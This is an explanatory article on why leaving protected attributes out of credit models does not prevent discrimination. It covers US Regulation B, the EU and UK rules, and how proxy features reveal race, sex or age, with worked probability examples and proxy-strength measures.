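# Fairness through unawareness in credit models: why removing protected attributes does not prevent discrimination

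## What fairness through unawareness means

Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model cannot discriminate by race, sex or a similar characteristic if it never receives that characteristic as an input. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, have kept such characteristics out of most consumer lending models since the 1970s. Computer scientists who study discrimination by algorithms have argued since at least 2008 that removing these characteristics does little on its own to guarantee that a model will not discriminate.

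### From application to decision

A credit model starts from data about an applicant. Some of it, such as income and the amount requested, comes from the application form. Much of the rest comes from credit bureaus, companies that compile records of what people have borrowed and how they have repaid. Each item is called a feature. The lender also has the features of past borrowers and knows how their loans turned out. A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a formula that predicts default from the features, and the lender then applies the formula to new applicants.

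The output is a predicted default risk, the share of people with these features who would fail to repay. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the general form of such a risk score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is the features and Y is the outcome, here default. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulters if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days, on at least one account, in the following 18 to 24 months.

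A lender can use predicted default risk to decide whom to approve by setting a cutoff based on its expected profit. Suppose the lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. Lending to someone with default risk p is profitable on average when (1 − p)g is greater than pl, or equivalently when p is below g/(g + l). Hardt and colleagues used a score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, which corresponded to an 18% chance of default on at least one account. The chance of default on an individual new loan was much lower, about 2%. A lender that breaks even at 18% loses about 4.6 times as much on a defaulter as it earns on a borrower who repays. Lenders can also use predicted risk to set interest rates, charging an applicant at 8% risk more than one at 3%. Errors in the prediction can therefore change whether applicants get loans and how much interest they pay.

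### Unequal results from a blind model

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate, such as race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status or age. The term in Regulation B is "prohibited basis", and in the technical literature the attribute is usually written as A.

US law has recognized two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute, whether openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact arises, even without a discriminatory motive, when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the lender either has no legitimate business need for the practice or could replace it with a less harmful one.

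A credit model can satisfy fairness through unawareness and still produce different approval rates for different groups. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves everyone whose predicted default risk is below 10%. It approves 600 people (60%) in one group and 420 (42%) in the other. The adverse impact ratio (AIR), the usual summary of such a gap, is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, here 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The model never receives anyone's group membership, and any two applicants with the same features get the same prediction. The gap exists because fewer members of the second group have the features that go with a low predicted risk, perhaps a long credit history and small balances.

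An AIR of 0.70 falls below the 0.8 threshold in a formal version of disparate impact that Hardt and colleagues describe, which is based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature. But the ratio doesn't show what caused the gap in approval rates. If the second group's applicants are more likely to default, the lender may have a business justification. If the model overstates their risk, the lender is turning away good customers. An AIR of 0.70 is therefore grounds for investigating the cause, but does not by itself establish disparate impact.

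### The definition

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal definition, under which an algorithm satisfies fairness through unawareness as long as its decision process does not explicitly use the protected attributes A. Any prediction Ŷ = f(X) that depends only on the remaining features X qualifies. A model is called aware if it receives the protected attribute as an input and blind if it does not.

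This gives applicants a real but narrow guarantee. Two people with identical features get identical predictions, whatever their race or sex. For groups it promises nothing, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Let f(x) equal 1 if the lender approves an applicant with features x, and 0 if not. The approval rate in group a is then

P(approved | A = a) = Σ f(x) · P(X = x | A = a),

with the sum running over every possible set of features. Unawareness requires the same f for both groups. It puts no limit on P(X = x | A = a), the mix of features within each group, and that mix is where the 60% and the 42% came from. A perfectly blind model is compatible with any AIR at all.

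The definition also allows some disparate treatment. A lender that picks certain ZIP codes to keep out a racial group is discriminating on purpose, even though its model is still a function of X only.

Unawareness is appealing partly because anyone can verify it by reading the list of inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course book for Stanford's MSE 125, presents it as the "folk theory" of fair machine learning and as the check that is easiest to perform but hardest to defend.

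### Four meanings of "blind"

People use "blind" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

Unawareness can extend to not collecting the protected attribute at all. Michael Rovatsos, in a University of Edinburgh teaching note, describes it as ignoring the attribute in training and "maybe not even collecting it". A lender with no record of its applicants' race cannot calculate an adverse impact ratio (AIR) by race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "unawareness" only for deliberate omission and treats data that is missing or legally unavailable as a separate problem. *Awareness in Practice* (Rieke, Bogen and Ahmed, 2020) found that US practice was inconsistent across employment, credit and health care, with some companies legally required to collect such data.

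A lender may hold data on a protected attribute but leave it out of training, so that the learning algorithm fits its formula only to the other features and the outcomes. The lender could still use the attribute when acting on the resulting score. For example, one method that Hardt and colleagues study takes a finished score and applies a different cutoff to each group, so the decision explicitly depends on the attribute even though the score can be computed without it.

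Developers can also leave the protected attribute out only at decision time. They might include it while they estimate the weights of the other features, and then give every applicant the same fixed value for it. The final prediction then depends only on the other features, which meets the wording of Kusner's definition. It fails the stricter definition in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), under which neither training nor decisions may use sensitive information directly. That paper treats unawareness as the only fairness setting consistent with the law in fields such as finance, so the choice of definition matters for lenders.

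Finally, "blind" may mean that nobody could work out the attribute from the data. This depends on the features, not the lender's conduct, and researchers can measure it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They evaluate it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the features fully reveal the attribute.

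Arguments for blindness often shift to this last meaning. Leaving race off the form, out of the training data and out of the decision does not make it impossible to infer. To prevent inference, a lender would have to find every proxy, meaning every feature or combination of features that carries information about race. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, a guide to the technique, calls this practically impossible when the data has many features.

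### Where the term comes from

Criticism of fairness through unawareness predates the term. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied decision rules that software extracts from records of past decisions, including a German credit dataset. They called removing all discriminatory attributes a naive approach and showed that it is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone has outside knowledge, such as census data.

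*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the paper by the same three computer scientists, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an example using data that doesn't include race. A rule found in the data shows that 95% of applicants from one New York neighborhood get a bad credit rating, against 25% in the city as a whole. According to census figures, 80% of the neighborhood's residents are black. Even if every resident with a good rating is black, at least 75% of all residents must be both black and badly rated, which is about 94% of the black residents. Black residents there therefore get bad ratings at no less than 3.7 times the city's rate, under a rule that never mentions race. By the same arithmetic, at least 75% of the neighborhood's other residents get bad ratings. The rule harms them too, but Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini consider it discriminatory because most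 of the people it applies to belong to one minority.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote of "fairness through blindness" and listed the ways around it in a "catalog of evils". One of their motivating cases was a credit card company that used web-tracking data to choose which cards to show first-time visitors to its site. They argued that deleting a person's stated sex or sexual orientation from a profile hides little when months of online activity remain. "Awareness" in their title refers to a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, such as how alike they are in creditworthiness, rather than to giving a model people's race. Their rule is that the difference in how a system treats two people may not exceed the distance between them on that measure. They admit that deciding who should draw up the measure is the hard part, and suggest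 a regulator or a civil rights organization.

The phrase had its present form by 2016, when Hardt and colleagues dismissed "fairness through unawareness" in one sentence as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features that can be used to predict the attribute. They credited the point to the 2008 paper. They also used the 2003 credit scores to compare several ways of setting cutoffs. The "race blind" method, a single cutoff for everybody, earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but it gave black people who would not have defaulted a much lower chance of a loan than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. This is evidence about using one cutoff on an existing score, not about removing race from a model's inputs.

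*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) argued that people care which features go into a decision as well as what the outcome is. The researchers asked 100 US online workers about nine features that a model might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Only 21% thought it fair to use race. The share was 42% if using race made the predictions more accurate, and 17% if it made black people more likely to get a high-risk rating. The sample was small and the subject was criminal justice, so the percentages can't be applied to lending. But they suggest that people object to using race partly because of the process itself, and a model that doesn't use race avoids that objection whatever its adverse impact ratio.

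Kusner and colleagues cited this work as a more general form of unawareness. They granted the basic version's "compelling simplicity" but objected that the remaining features can contain discriminatory information that is not obvious at first. Earlier critics had complained that removing the protected attribute does too little. Kusner and colleagues used an example from car insurance to show that removing it can also introduce unfairness where there was none.

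A credit model without protected attributes can fail in three ways. First, the remaining features can serve as proxies for a removed attribute, so the model makes much the same predictions as it would have made with it. Second, if the removed attribute helps predict default, removing it can change the weights of correlated features, so that applicants gain or lose from features that are less predictive of their own risk than the weights imply. Third, if people with the same credit record repay at different rates in different groups, a single formula can be miscalibrated, overstating default risk in one group and understating it in another.

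## How Regulation B keeps protected attributes out of credit models

US lenders leave protected attributes out of their models mainly because federal law requires it. Congress wrote the basic prohibition in 1974, when loan officers still decided most applications case by case, and regulators applied it to scoring formulas as these became common. Regulation B limits what lenders may ask applicants and what information they may use. It is strictest about race and sex, allows models to use age under certain conditions, and names only a handful of proxies.

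### The 1974 Act and the 1976 amendments

Before 1974, lenders could ask a married woman whether she planned to have children or what birth control she used, and could require a single woman to get her father's signature, according to DocsTeach's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Voices on Independence* (2024) describes how women's organizations gathered thousands of letters about this treatment and secured hearings before the National Commission on Consumer Finance in May 1972. Representative Bella Abzug's bill stalled, partly because she did not sit on the banking committee. Emily Card, a congressional fellow, then persuaded Senator William Brock to take up the cause. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act became law on October 28, 1974, and covered only sex and marital status.

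Lenders' caution about women seems to have had little basis in repayment records. Reizenstein's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1981) cites studies that found women, especially single women, to be better credit risks than men. Forbidding a loan officer to consider sex helps women if the officer wrongly believes that they default more often. But if women do repay more reliably, a formula fitted to repayment records could score them higher for being women, and the same prohibition removes that advantage. The Act did not distinguish between these situations. Its stated purpose was to make credit equally available to creditworthy customers "without regard to sex or marital status" (reprinted in Teaching Legal History, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974)*, 1974).

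A House committee explained in a 1975 report that Congress had passed the Act in the closing days of a session and had no time to cover other kinds of discrimination. The report is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the bill that widened the Act. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had recommended adding race, color, religion and national origin as early as October 1973. The fair housing law of 1968 already covered mortgages, but not other credit. The Ford administration also had a foreign policy reason to support the bill, which White House staff described as a way to deal with allegations of religious discrimination connected with the Arab boycott.

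In March 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age to the list. It also protected people whose income comes from public assistance and people who exercise their rights under consumer credit law. The new prohibitions took effect a year later.

Under a clause in the House version of the 1976 bill, a creditor would not have violated the Act if it excluded the listed characteristics when determining creditworthiness. The committee mainly wanted to spare small merchants from keeping records on their customers' race and age, and it added that plaintiffs could still use population statistics to help prove discrimination. Congress dropped the clause during negotiations between the House and Senate. The law therefore required lenders to disregard protected attributes but did not guarantee that doing so would protect them from discrimination claims.

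### What lenders may not ask

The Federal Reserve Board issued the first Regulation B in 1975 and revised it in 1977 to implement the expanded Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. This history comes from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that made the latest changes, which took effect on July 21, 2026.

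Regulation B first limits what lenders can ask. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may request any information, with listed exceptions. The most important exception forbids asking about the race, color, religion, national origin or sex of the applicant or anyone else connected with the transaction. An application form may offer titles such as Ms. or Mr. if it makes clear that choosing one is optional. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2022), a Federal Reserve publication, explains that the ban is meant to make discrimination less likely by keeping this information from creditors.

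The limits on marital status are looser. A lender may not ask about it when someone applies alone for unsecured credit, such as a credit card, unless the applicant lives in a community property state or relies on property there to repay. In those states, spouses generally share ownership of what either acquires during the marriage. For other kinds of credit, the lender may ask, but only using the terms "married", "unmarried" and "separated". A lender may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependents, but not about birth control or plans to have children.

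In its official commentary, the CFPB accepts that some permitted questions may reveal information a lender is forbidden to ask for directly. A lender may ask whether an applicant pays alimony, who else is liable for the applicant's debts and who owns the applicant's assets, because the answers are relevant to credit, even though any of them may reveal a spouse or former spouse. A lender may therefore be able to infer whether a card applicant is married without asking, and so may a model that the lender fits to the same data.

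Age is not on the list of forbidden questions, and neither is immigration status. Lenders routinely hold both.

### What lenders may not use

The second set of limits applies to information a lender already has, no matter how the lender got it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* again begins with a broad permission for creditors to consider any information they obtain, so long as they do not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. It then adds two specific bans.

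Section 1002.6(b)(1) bars lenders from considering any prohibited basis when they assess creditworthiness by any method, including a loan officer's judgment, a points-based scorecard or a machine-learning model. The ban applies to every protected attribute, including marital status, age and public assistance income, except where the regulation provides otherwise.

Section 1002.6(b)(9) covers only race, color, religion, national origin and sex, but it applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, which the CFPB defines to include investigation procedures, loan terms and debt collection. For example, a lender may not use race to decide whose income to verify or which late payers to call first. Lenders also may not consider a person's decision not to disclose these attributes. A model with a feature for "declined to state race" would therefore break the rule, even though the feature does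 not identify anyone's race. The rule presumably covers nondisclosure because people who decline may differ from people who answer.

Regulation B also covers the protected attributes of people other than the applicant. Under the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a creditor may not discriminate against an applicant because of the race of other residents in the neighborhood where the collateral is located. Adding the racial composition of a census tract to a mortgage model would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

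For scoring models, the commentary summarizes these rules in one sentence: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." It adds that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. This reasoning, which also underlies fairness through unawareness, guarantees nothing about how a formula's results will differ between groups.

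Both bans concern evaluating applicants or conducting a credit transaction, and neither mentions the earlier stage of fitting a formula to old loans. It is therefore less clear whether a developer may use race or sex to estimate the other weights and then drop that variable.

### Why models may use age

The exception for age came from a compromise between the House and the Senate in 1976. The House committee had heard about lenders that cut people off at around 65, including a bank that made its overdraft customers agree not to write checks on those accounts after turning 64. It had also seen figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward, where debts six to eight months overdue made up 0.93% of balances among customers aged 18 to 24 and 0.15% among those aged 65 and over. Other creditors told the committee that the elderly were their best customers.

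Age clearly predicted repayment, and older applicants, whom Congress wanted to protect, repaid more reliably. The House bill let lenders consider age in assessing creditworthiness only to extend credit to an age group that might not otherwise qualify. The Senate bill let scoring systems consider age and public assistance income, provided the systems were scientifically sound. The final Act let scoring systems consider age but not public assistance income, and prohibited them from assigning a negative value to old age.

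Regulation B sets two conditions for scoring age directly. First, the scoring system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the CFPB definition, developers must base it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build it for the lender's legitimate business interests and use accepted statistical methods. The lender must also revalidate it periodically, though the commentary sets no interval. A lender that buys a system from someone else must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough data. A system that fails these tests counts as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's opinion, and may not score age directly. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only as it bears on something else, such as whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income to finish repaying the loan.

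The second condition protects applicants aged 62 or over. Their age may not earn them fewer points than the lender's experience warrants, or fewer than the most favored group of younger applicants. If d is the number of points that the lender's own records would justify for older applicants, the rule amounts to

points for age 62+ ≥ max(d, highest points for any age group under 62).

Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 35 points to those aged 45 to 61. If the lender's records justify only 28 points for applicants aged 62 and over, it must still give them 35. The score then slightly understates their risk, which the law accepts for their benefit. If the records justify 40 points, the lender must give them 40. Applicants under 30 have no such protection, so the lender may score them as low for their age as its data supports.

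Lenders may also divide applicants by age and use a different scorecard for each group. In the CFPB commentary's example, one card covers people in their twenties or younger and another covers everybody else. A lender might do this because the same feature can mean different things at different ages. A two-year credit history, for example, is normal at 22 but unusual at 50. A 29-year-old and a 30-year-old with identical records can then get different predictions, so the system as a whole is aware of age by the usual technical definition. The commentary nevertheless treats the card for the broad age range as one that does not score age. The lender must show that the system does not count older applicants' age against them only if it puts them on a card of their own or on one for a narrower age range.

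Nothing similar exists for race or sex. A lender that used separate scorecards for men and women would violate § 1002.6(b)(1) and § 1002.6(b)(9), regardless of how accurate the scorecards were or which sex they favored. The House committee wrote in 1975 that a creditor could not use race, color, religion, national origin or sex "under any circumstances" in deciding whether to grant credit. The committee gave statistical evidence about age but none about the other attributes. The difference in treatment therefore seems to reflect a judgment about which distinctions are acceptable more than a finding about which attributes predict default.

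### When lenders must or may collect the data

Mortgage lenders must collect much of the information that other lenders are not allowed to ask for. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* applies to loans for buying or refinancing the applicant's main home. The lender must ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, and must explain that the federal government requests the information to monitor compliance with antidiscrimination law. Applicants may refuse, in which case the lender must note their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their surname or, when it can see them, their appearance. A separate regulation under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act extends reporting to other home loans.

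A mortgage lender thus holds data on race that it is not allowed to consider in deciding on a loan. A credit card or auto lender generally is not allowed to obtain this data from applicants, which makes it much harder to find out whether a model produces unequal results. Section 1002.5 makes another exception for small-business lending, where certain lenders must ask about the ethnicity, race and sex of a firm's principal owners. The CFPB narrowed that requirement in May 2026 by excluding merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and small transactions, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*.

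Any lender may ask about race or sex as part of a "self-test" of its compliance, provided it tells people they don't have to answer. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* gives two main examples: sending in fictitious applicants to see how staff treat them, and surveying mortgage applicants. If the test finds a likely violation and the lender corrects it, regulators and plaintiffs cannot use the results against the lender in a case under the Act.

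The self-test exception is better suited to checking loan officers than models. A self-test must create information that the lender could not derive from its own files, and the commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. The obvious way to check a model, though, is to run past applications through it and compare the results by group. A lender may do this with any data it lawfully holds, but § 1002.15 does not protect the findings. The lender may then hesitate to look for a problem that a plaintiff could later use against it, although attorney–client privilege may offer some protection.

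### Special purpose credit programs

In 1976, Congress also allowed lending programs that deliberately favor a disadvantaged group. The House committee had heard of "golden years" loans for elderly people with low incomes and programs for young couples with no credit record. The Act lets lenders turn away people outside the intended group in three kinds of program: those that federal or state law authorizes, those that nonprofit organizations run for their members or for disadvantaged people, and those that for-profit lenders offer to meet "special social needs".

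For decades, the third kind of program gave ordinary banks a lawful way to consider race. The version of the rule on the CFPB (2024) website listed race, national origin and sex as examples of characteristics that a program could require participants to have in common. In December 2020, the agency issued an opinion encouraging such programs. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 2020 Advisory Opinion on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, a lender could limit a program by race or sex if it could show that the group would probably not get credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms.

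The 2026 rule ended this. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs*, a program that a for-profit organization offers or takes part in may not use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It may still use other protected attributes, such as age or religion, but under much stricter conditions. The lender must show that no program without that criterion would work. It must also have evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that characteristic, since evidence that the group tends to pay more is no longer enough.

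The ban does not cover purely nonprofit programs or programs authorized by federal or state law. But the National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups. That seems right for programs based on race or sex, and plausible for the rest because the rule demands evidence about each borrower. A lender could still design a program around a neutral criterion such as having no credit record. The 2026 rule brought US law closer to complete blindness to race and sex in commercial lending than it had been since the 1970s.

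### The EU and the UK

European law addresses the same problem mainly through data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. Sex, age and marital status are not special categories, but separate equality laws restrict how lenders treat people on some of these grounds.

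The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, is closer to Regulation B. It forbids lenders to use special-category data or information from social networks when assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. The ban covers health data, although health is not a prohibited basis under Regulation B.

EU law is more open to using sensitive data for testing. The AI Act of 2024 classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5), as adopted, lets developers of high-risk systems process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A European developer may therefore be allowed to use ethnicity data to check a consumer credit model, while a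 US card lender could ask applicants about ethnicity only under the rules for self-tests.

The UK kept the EU's special categories when it left the bloc. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organizations to process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about the people concerned. Age is again an exception, because the Equality Act 2010 lets a financial firm consider a customer's age when assessing risk if it relies on relevant information from a reasonably reliable source.

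### The proxies that Regulation B names

Regulation B's restrictions extend slightly beyond the protected attributes. Lenders also may not consider whether a telephone is listed in the applicant's name, although they may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone. Households often had a single listing, commonly under the husband's name, so favoring applicants with a listing would have disadvantaged many married women, even if the lender never considered sex or marital status. Knowing that the home had a working telephone was nearly as useful as knowing about a listing for judging whether the lender could reach the borrower.

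A second provision forbids lenders to use "aggregate statistics", even accurate ones, on how likely any category of people is to have children, or to lose income as a result. A third forbids them to discount income because it comes from part-time work or a pension. Lenders must judge how reliable the income is from the applicant's own circumstances, and the CFPB commentary specifically rules out statistical measures derived from a group. This rule is hard to apply to a scoring model, which uses the experience of past borrowers to assess new ones. The commentary partly resolves the difficulty by letting lenders score total income without assessing the reliability of each source.

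For credit history, the regulation changes the features a model uses instead of removing one. A lender that considers credit history must include accounts that the applicant shares with a spouse. At the applicant's request, the lender must also consider an account in the name of a spouse or former spouse if the applicant can show that it accurately reflects his or her own creditworthiness. Without these rules, a woman who had managed her household's debts for 20 years might appear to have no credit history, even if the model did not use her sex.

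These provisions show that regulators understood the proxy problem long before computer scientists named it. But the list is short, reflects the lending practices of the 1970s, and omits ZIP codes, shopping habits, choice of phone and browsing history. Lenders can read these omissions as permission, since § 1002.6(a) allows them to consider any information that they do not use to discriminate. Regulation B also expressly allows some features that correlate with protected attributes. A lender may not use national origin, but it may distinguish between a long-term permanent resident and someone on a student visa, because immigration status may affect the lender's ability to collect the debt.

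Until July 2026, an unnamed proxy could also be unlawful because of its results, under the "effects test" that the CFPB has now removed from the regulation. The commentary now prohibits neutral criteria only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. This covers a manager who picks ZIP codes to keep out black applicants, but not a learning algorithm that gives a ZIP code heavy weight because it predicts default, at least if nobody at the lender chose the feature for its connection with race.

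The commentary is not wholly consistent on this point. In its general discussion of discrimination, the CFPB still describes disparate treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". A plaintiff could argue that this covers a lender that keeps using a feature after learning that it mostly stands in for race. The newer wording on proxies favors the lender if it keeps the feature because the feature predicts default.

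Even a much longer list would cover features one at a time, so it would miss information about race or sex that an address, a work history and a set of credit accounts reveal only in combination.

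## How the remaining features reveal the removed attribute

Race, sex and age affect where people live, what their parents named them, what work they do and how long they have been borrowing. Features that record these facts therefore carry traces of a protected attribute after it is removed, which is called redundant encoding. A lender can hold many such traces without its credit model using them, so it helps to ask first how much they reveal and then whether and how a model uses them.

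### From one proxy to a hundred weak ones

Some features nearly reveal the removed attribute by themselves. Researchers often test fairness methods on the Adult dataset, which contains about 48,000 records from a 1994 US census. Deleting its sex column hides little, because another column describes many people's relationship to their household as "Husband" or "Wife". Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that these two values act as proxies for being male and female.

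A surname or a ZIP code alone usually reveals less about an applicant's ethnicity than the two together. Suppose that 20% of a lender's applicants belong to some ethnic group, so the odds of membership are 1 to 4. One applicant has a surname that is four times as common inside the group as outside it, which raises the odds to 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. Group members are also three times as likely as non-members to live in her ZIP code. If surname and ZIP code are independent both among members and among non-members, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. The ZIP code alone would have given only 43%.

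Features that each say very little can go further still if there are enough of them. Take two groups of equal size and a set of yes/no features, such as whether someone has a store card, that each point to the right group 60% of the time. Guess each person's group by majority vote. With three features, the guess is right when at least two of them are right, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For any odd number n of independent features, the probability is

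P(right) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. It comes to about 85% for 25 features and 98% for 101. No single feature in the set would look suspicious to a compliance officer.

Small groups are harder to pick out. If a group makes up 100 of 1,000 applicants, the 25-feature vote identifies 85 of its members but also wrongly picks about 140 of the other 900 applicants, so fewer than four in ten of the people it picks are members. With 101 features, more than eight in ten of the people picked are members.

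The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each group, and real ones are not. Someone with a mortgage probably also has home insurance and a long credit history, so the three features partly repeat each other. If any two features have a correlation of ρ among members of the same group, n of them are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at only 0.1, 25 features are worth about seven and 101 are worth about nine, and the majority vote is right 71% and 73% of the time instead of 85% and 98%. However many features of this kind a lender adds, the figure never gets much past 74%. Large datasets therefore reveal less than a count of their columns would suggest.

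Two features can together reveal a person's group even when neither does alone. Suppose half the people in each group answer yes to each of two questions, but the two answers always match in one group and never match in the other. Comparing the answers then identifies the group exactly. Decision trees and neural networks can use such a pattern, but an ordinary scorecard, which adds up points for each feature separately, cannot unless its developer builds it in.

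### When a credit model uses the information

A learning algorithm has no instruction to work out anybody's race. It fits whatever patterns predict default, and race comes into the result only if race would have helped. The rules of probability make this precise. For an applicant with features x, an accurate blind model's prediction is

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(A = a | X = x),

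summed over the groups a. The first term is the default risk of people in group a who have these features. The second is the probability that someone with these features belongs to group a. A blind model's prediction is thus an average of the predictions that an aware model would make, weighted by how likely the applicant is to belong to each group.

Suppose that, among people with a certain credit record, 12% of one group default and 6% of the other. If the two groups are equally common among people with this record, the blind model predicts a 9% risk of default for all of them. Suppose the model is then given 25 weak features that are related to default only through group membership. If together they make it 85% likely that an applicant belongs to the first group, her predicted risk rises to 11.1%. If they make it 98% likely, her predicted risk is 11.9%, almost exactly the 12% that an aware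 model would predict.

However, the weights make no difference if people with the same features default at the same rate in both groups. Even if the lender's features identified everyone's race, that information would not improve its model's predictions.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) base a legal theory on much the same distinction. They call an attribute "directly predictive" if no neutral data available to the model captures its predictive power more directly. They argue that when the law forbids the use of such an attribute, a model with enough data will almost inevitably find proxies for it, and that removing the obvious proxies only makes the model rely on less obvious ones.

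They describe several ways this can happen. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so no other data could make it irrelevant to a life insurer, and a model without the test result would rely on family history or visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had trouble measuring care. Sex should become less predictive as tracking devices record sudden stops. Sex may also predict performance in a job that requires height, but only until the employer records applicants' heights.

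Race in lending seems closer to the driving and height examples than to Huntington's disease. If black and white applicants with the same credit file default at different rates, the likely reasons are things the file leaves out, such as savings, job security or relatives who can help in a bad month. Richer data makes it easier for a blind model to infer group membership, but it also reduces the unexplained difference in risk that makes membership useful for predicting default. Prince and Schwarcz stress the first effect, although they accept that the kind of proxying in the height example should decline as models get better data. Which effect is larger probably depends on what data a lender adds. Browsing history may reveal a lot about applicants' group membership and little about their finances, while bank balances bear directly on whether they can pay.

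### Measuring the strength of a proxy

The simplest measure is the correlation between a feature and the attribute. Another is how well a model can predict the attribute from the feature, usually expressed as an AUC. A third is mutual information, which compares how often each feature value and group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) · ln [ P(x, a) / (P(x) · P(a)) ].

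Mutual information is zero if the feature carries no information about the group, and for two groups of equal size it reaches 0.69 nats if the feature identifies the group completely. A feature from the majority-vote example would look weak on all three measures, with a correlation of 0.2 with the group, an AUC of 0.6 and mutual information of 0.02 nats.

Ceccon and colleagues consider all the features together, which reveals information missing from these figures. They also strengthened the proxies by adding an artificial one, and weakened them by deleting the best remaining predictors of the protected attribute one by one. Across seven datasets, including one on German credit, they found that having few members of a disadvantaged group in the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Proxies did far more harm when combined with biased labels, meaning that the training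 data wrongly recorded good outcomes in the disadvantaged group as bad ones. This makes sense because a model without the protected attribute can learn an error that affects one group only if it can infer group membership from other features.

Sharma objects to measures that average over everybody, because a feature may reveal nothing about the protected attribute for most people but a great deal for a few, and a flexible model can treat those few differently. His test divides a feature's range into regions, finds the region where the protected group's share is highest, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold.

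A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. To reach a 95% share, a group that makes up half the population needs a region 19 times as common among its members as among other people, while a group that makes up 3% needs one 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this multiple, known as the Bayes factor B, and derives the threshold from it. For a group whose share of the population is π,

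T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

He tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20% of the population. With B set at 19, the threshold was 0.83. One feature rose steadily with the probability of membership, another had a single pocket in the middle of its range where members were concentrated, and a third was a yes/no feature to which only 1% of people answered yes. At one of the stronger settings, all three exceeded the threshold, but the usual measures gave very different readings:

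| Feature | Highest group share in any region | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.263 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.012 |

The pocket's AUC is low probably because the calculation ranks people by the feature's raw value, and a prediction model that could single out the pocket would do better. Such a model would not fix the rare value's low AUC, because so few people have that value. But a value that 1% of applicants share can't change a group's approval rate very much either. Sharma's measure is therefore useful for checking whether a model could single out particular people, and the averages for estimating how a whole group will fare.

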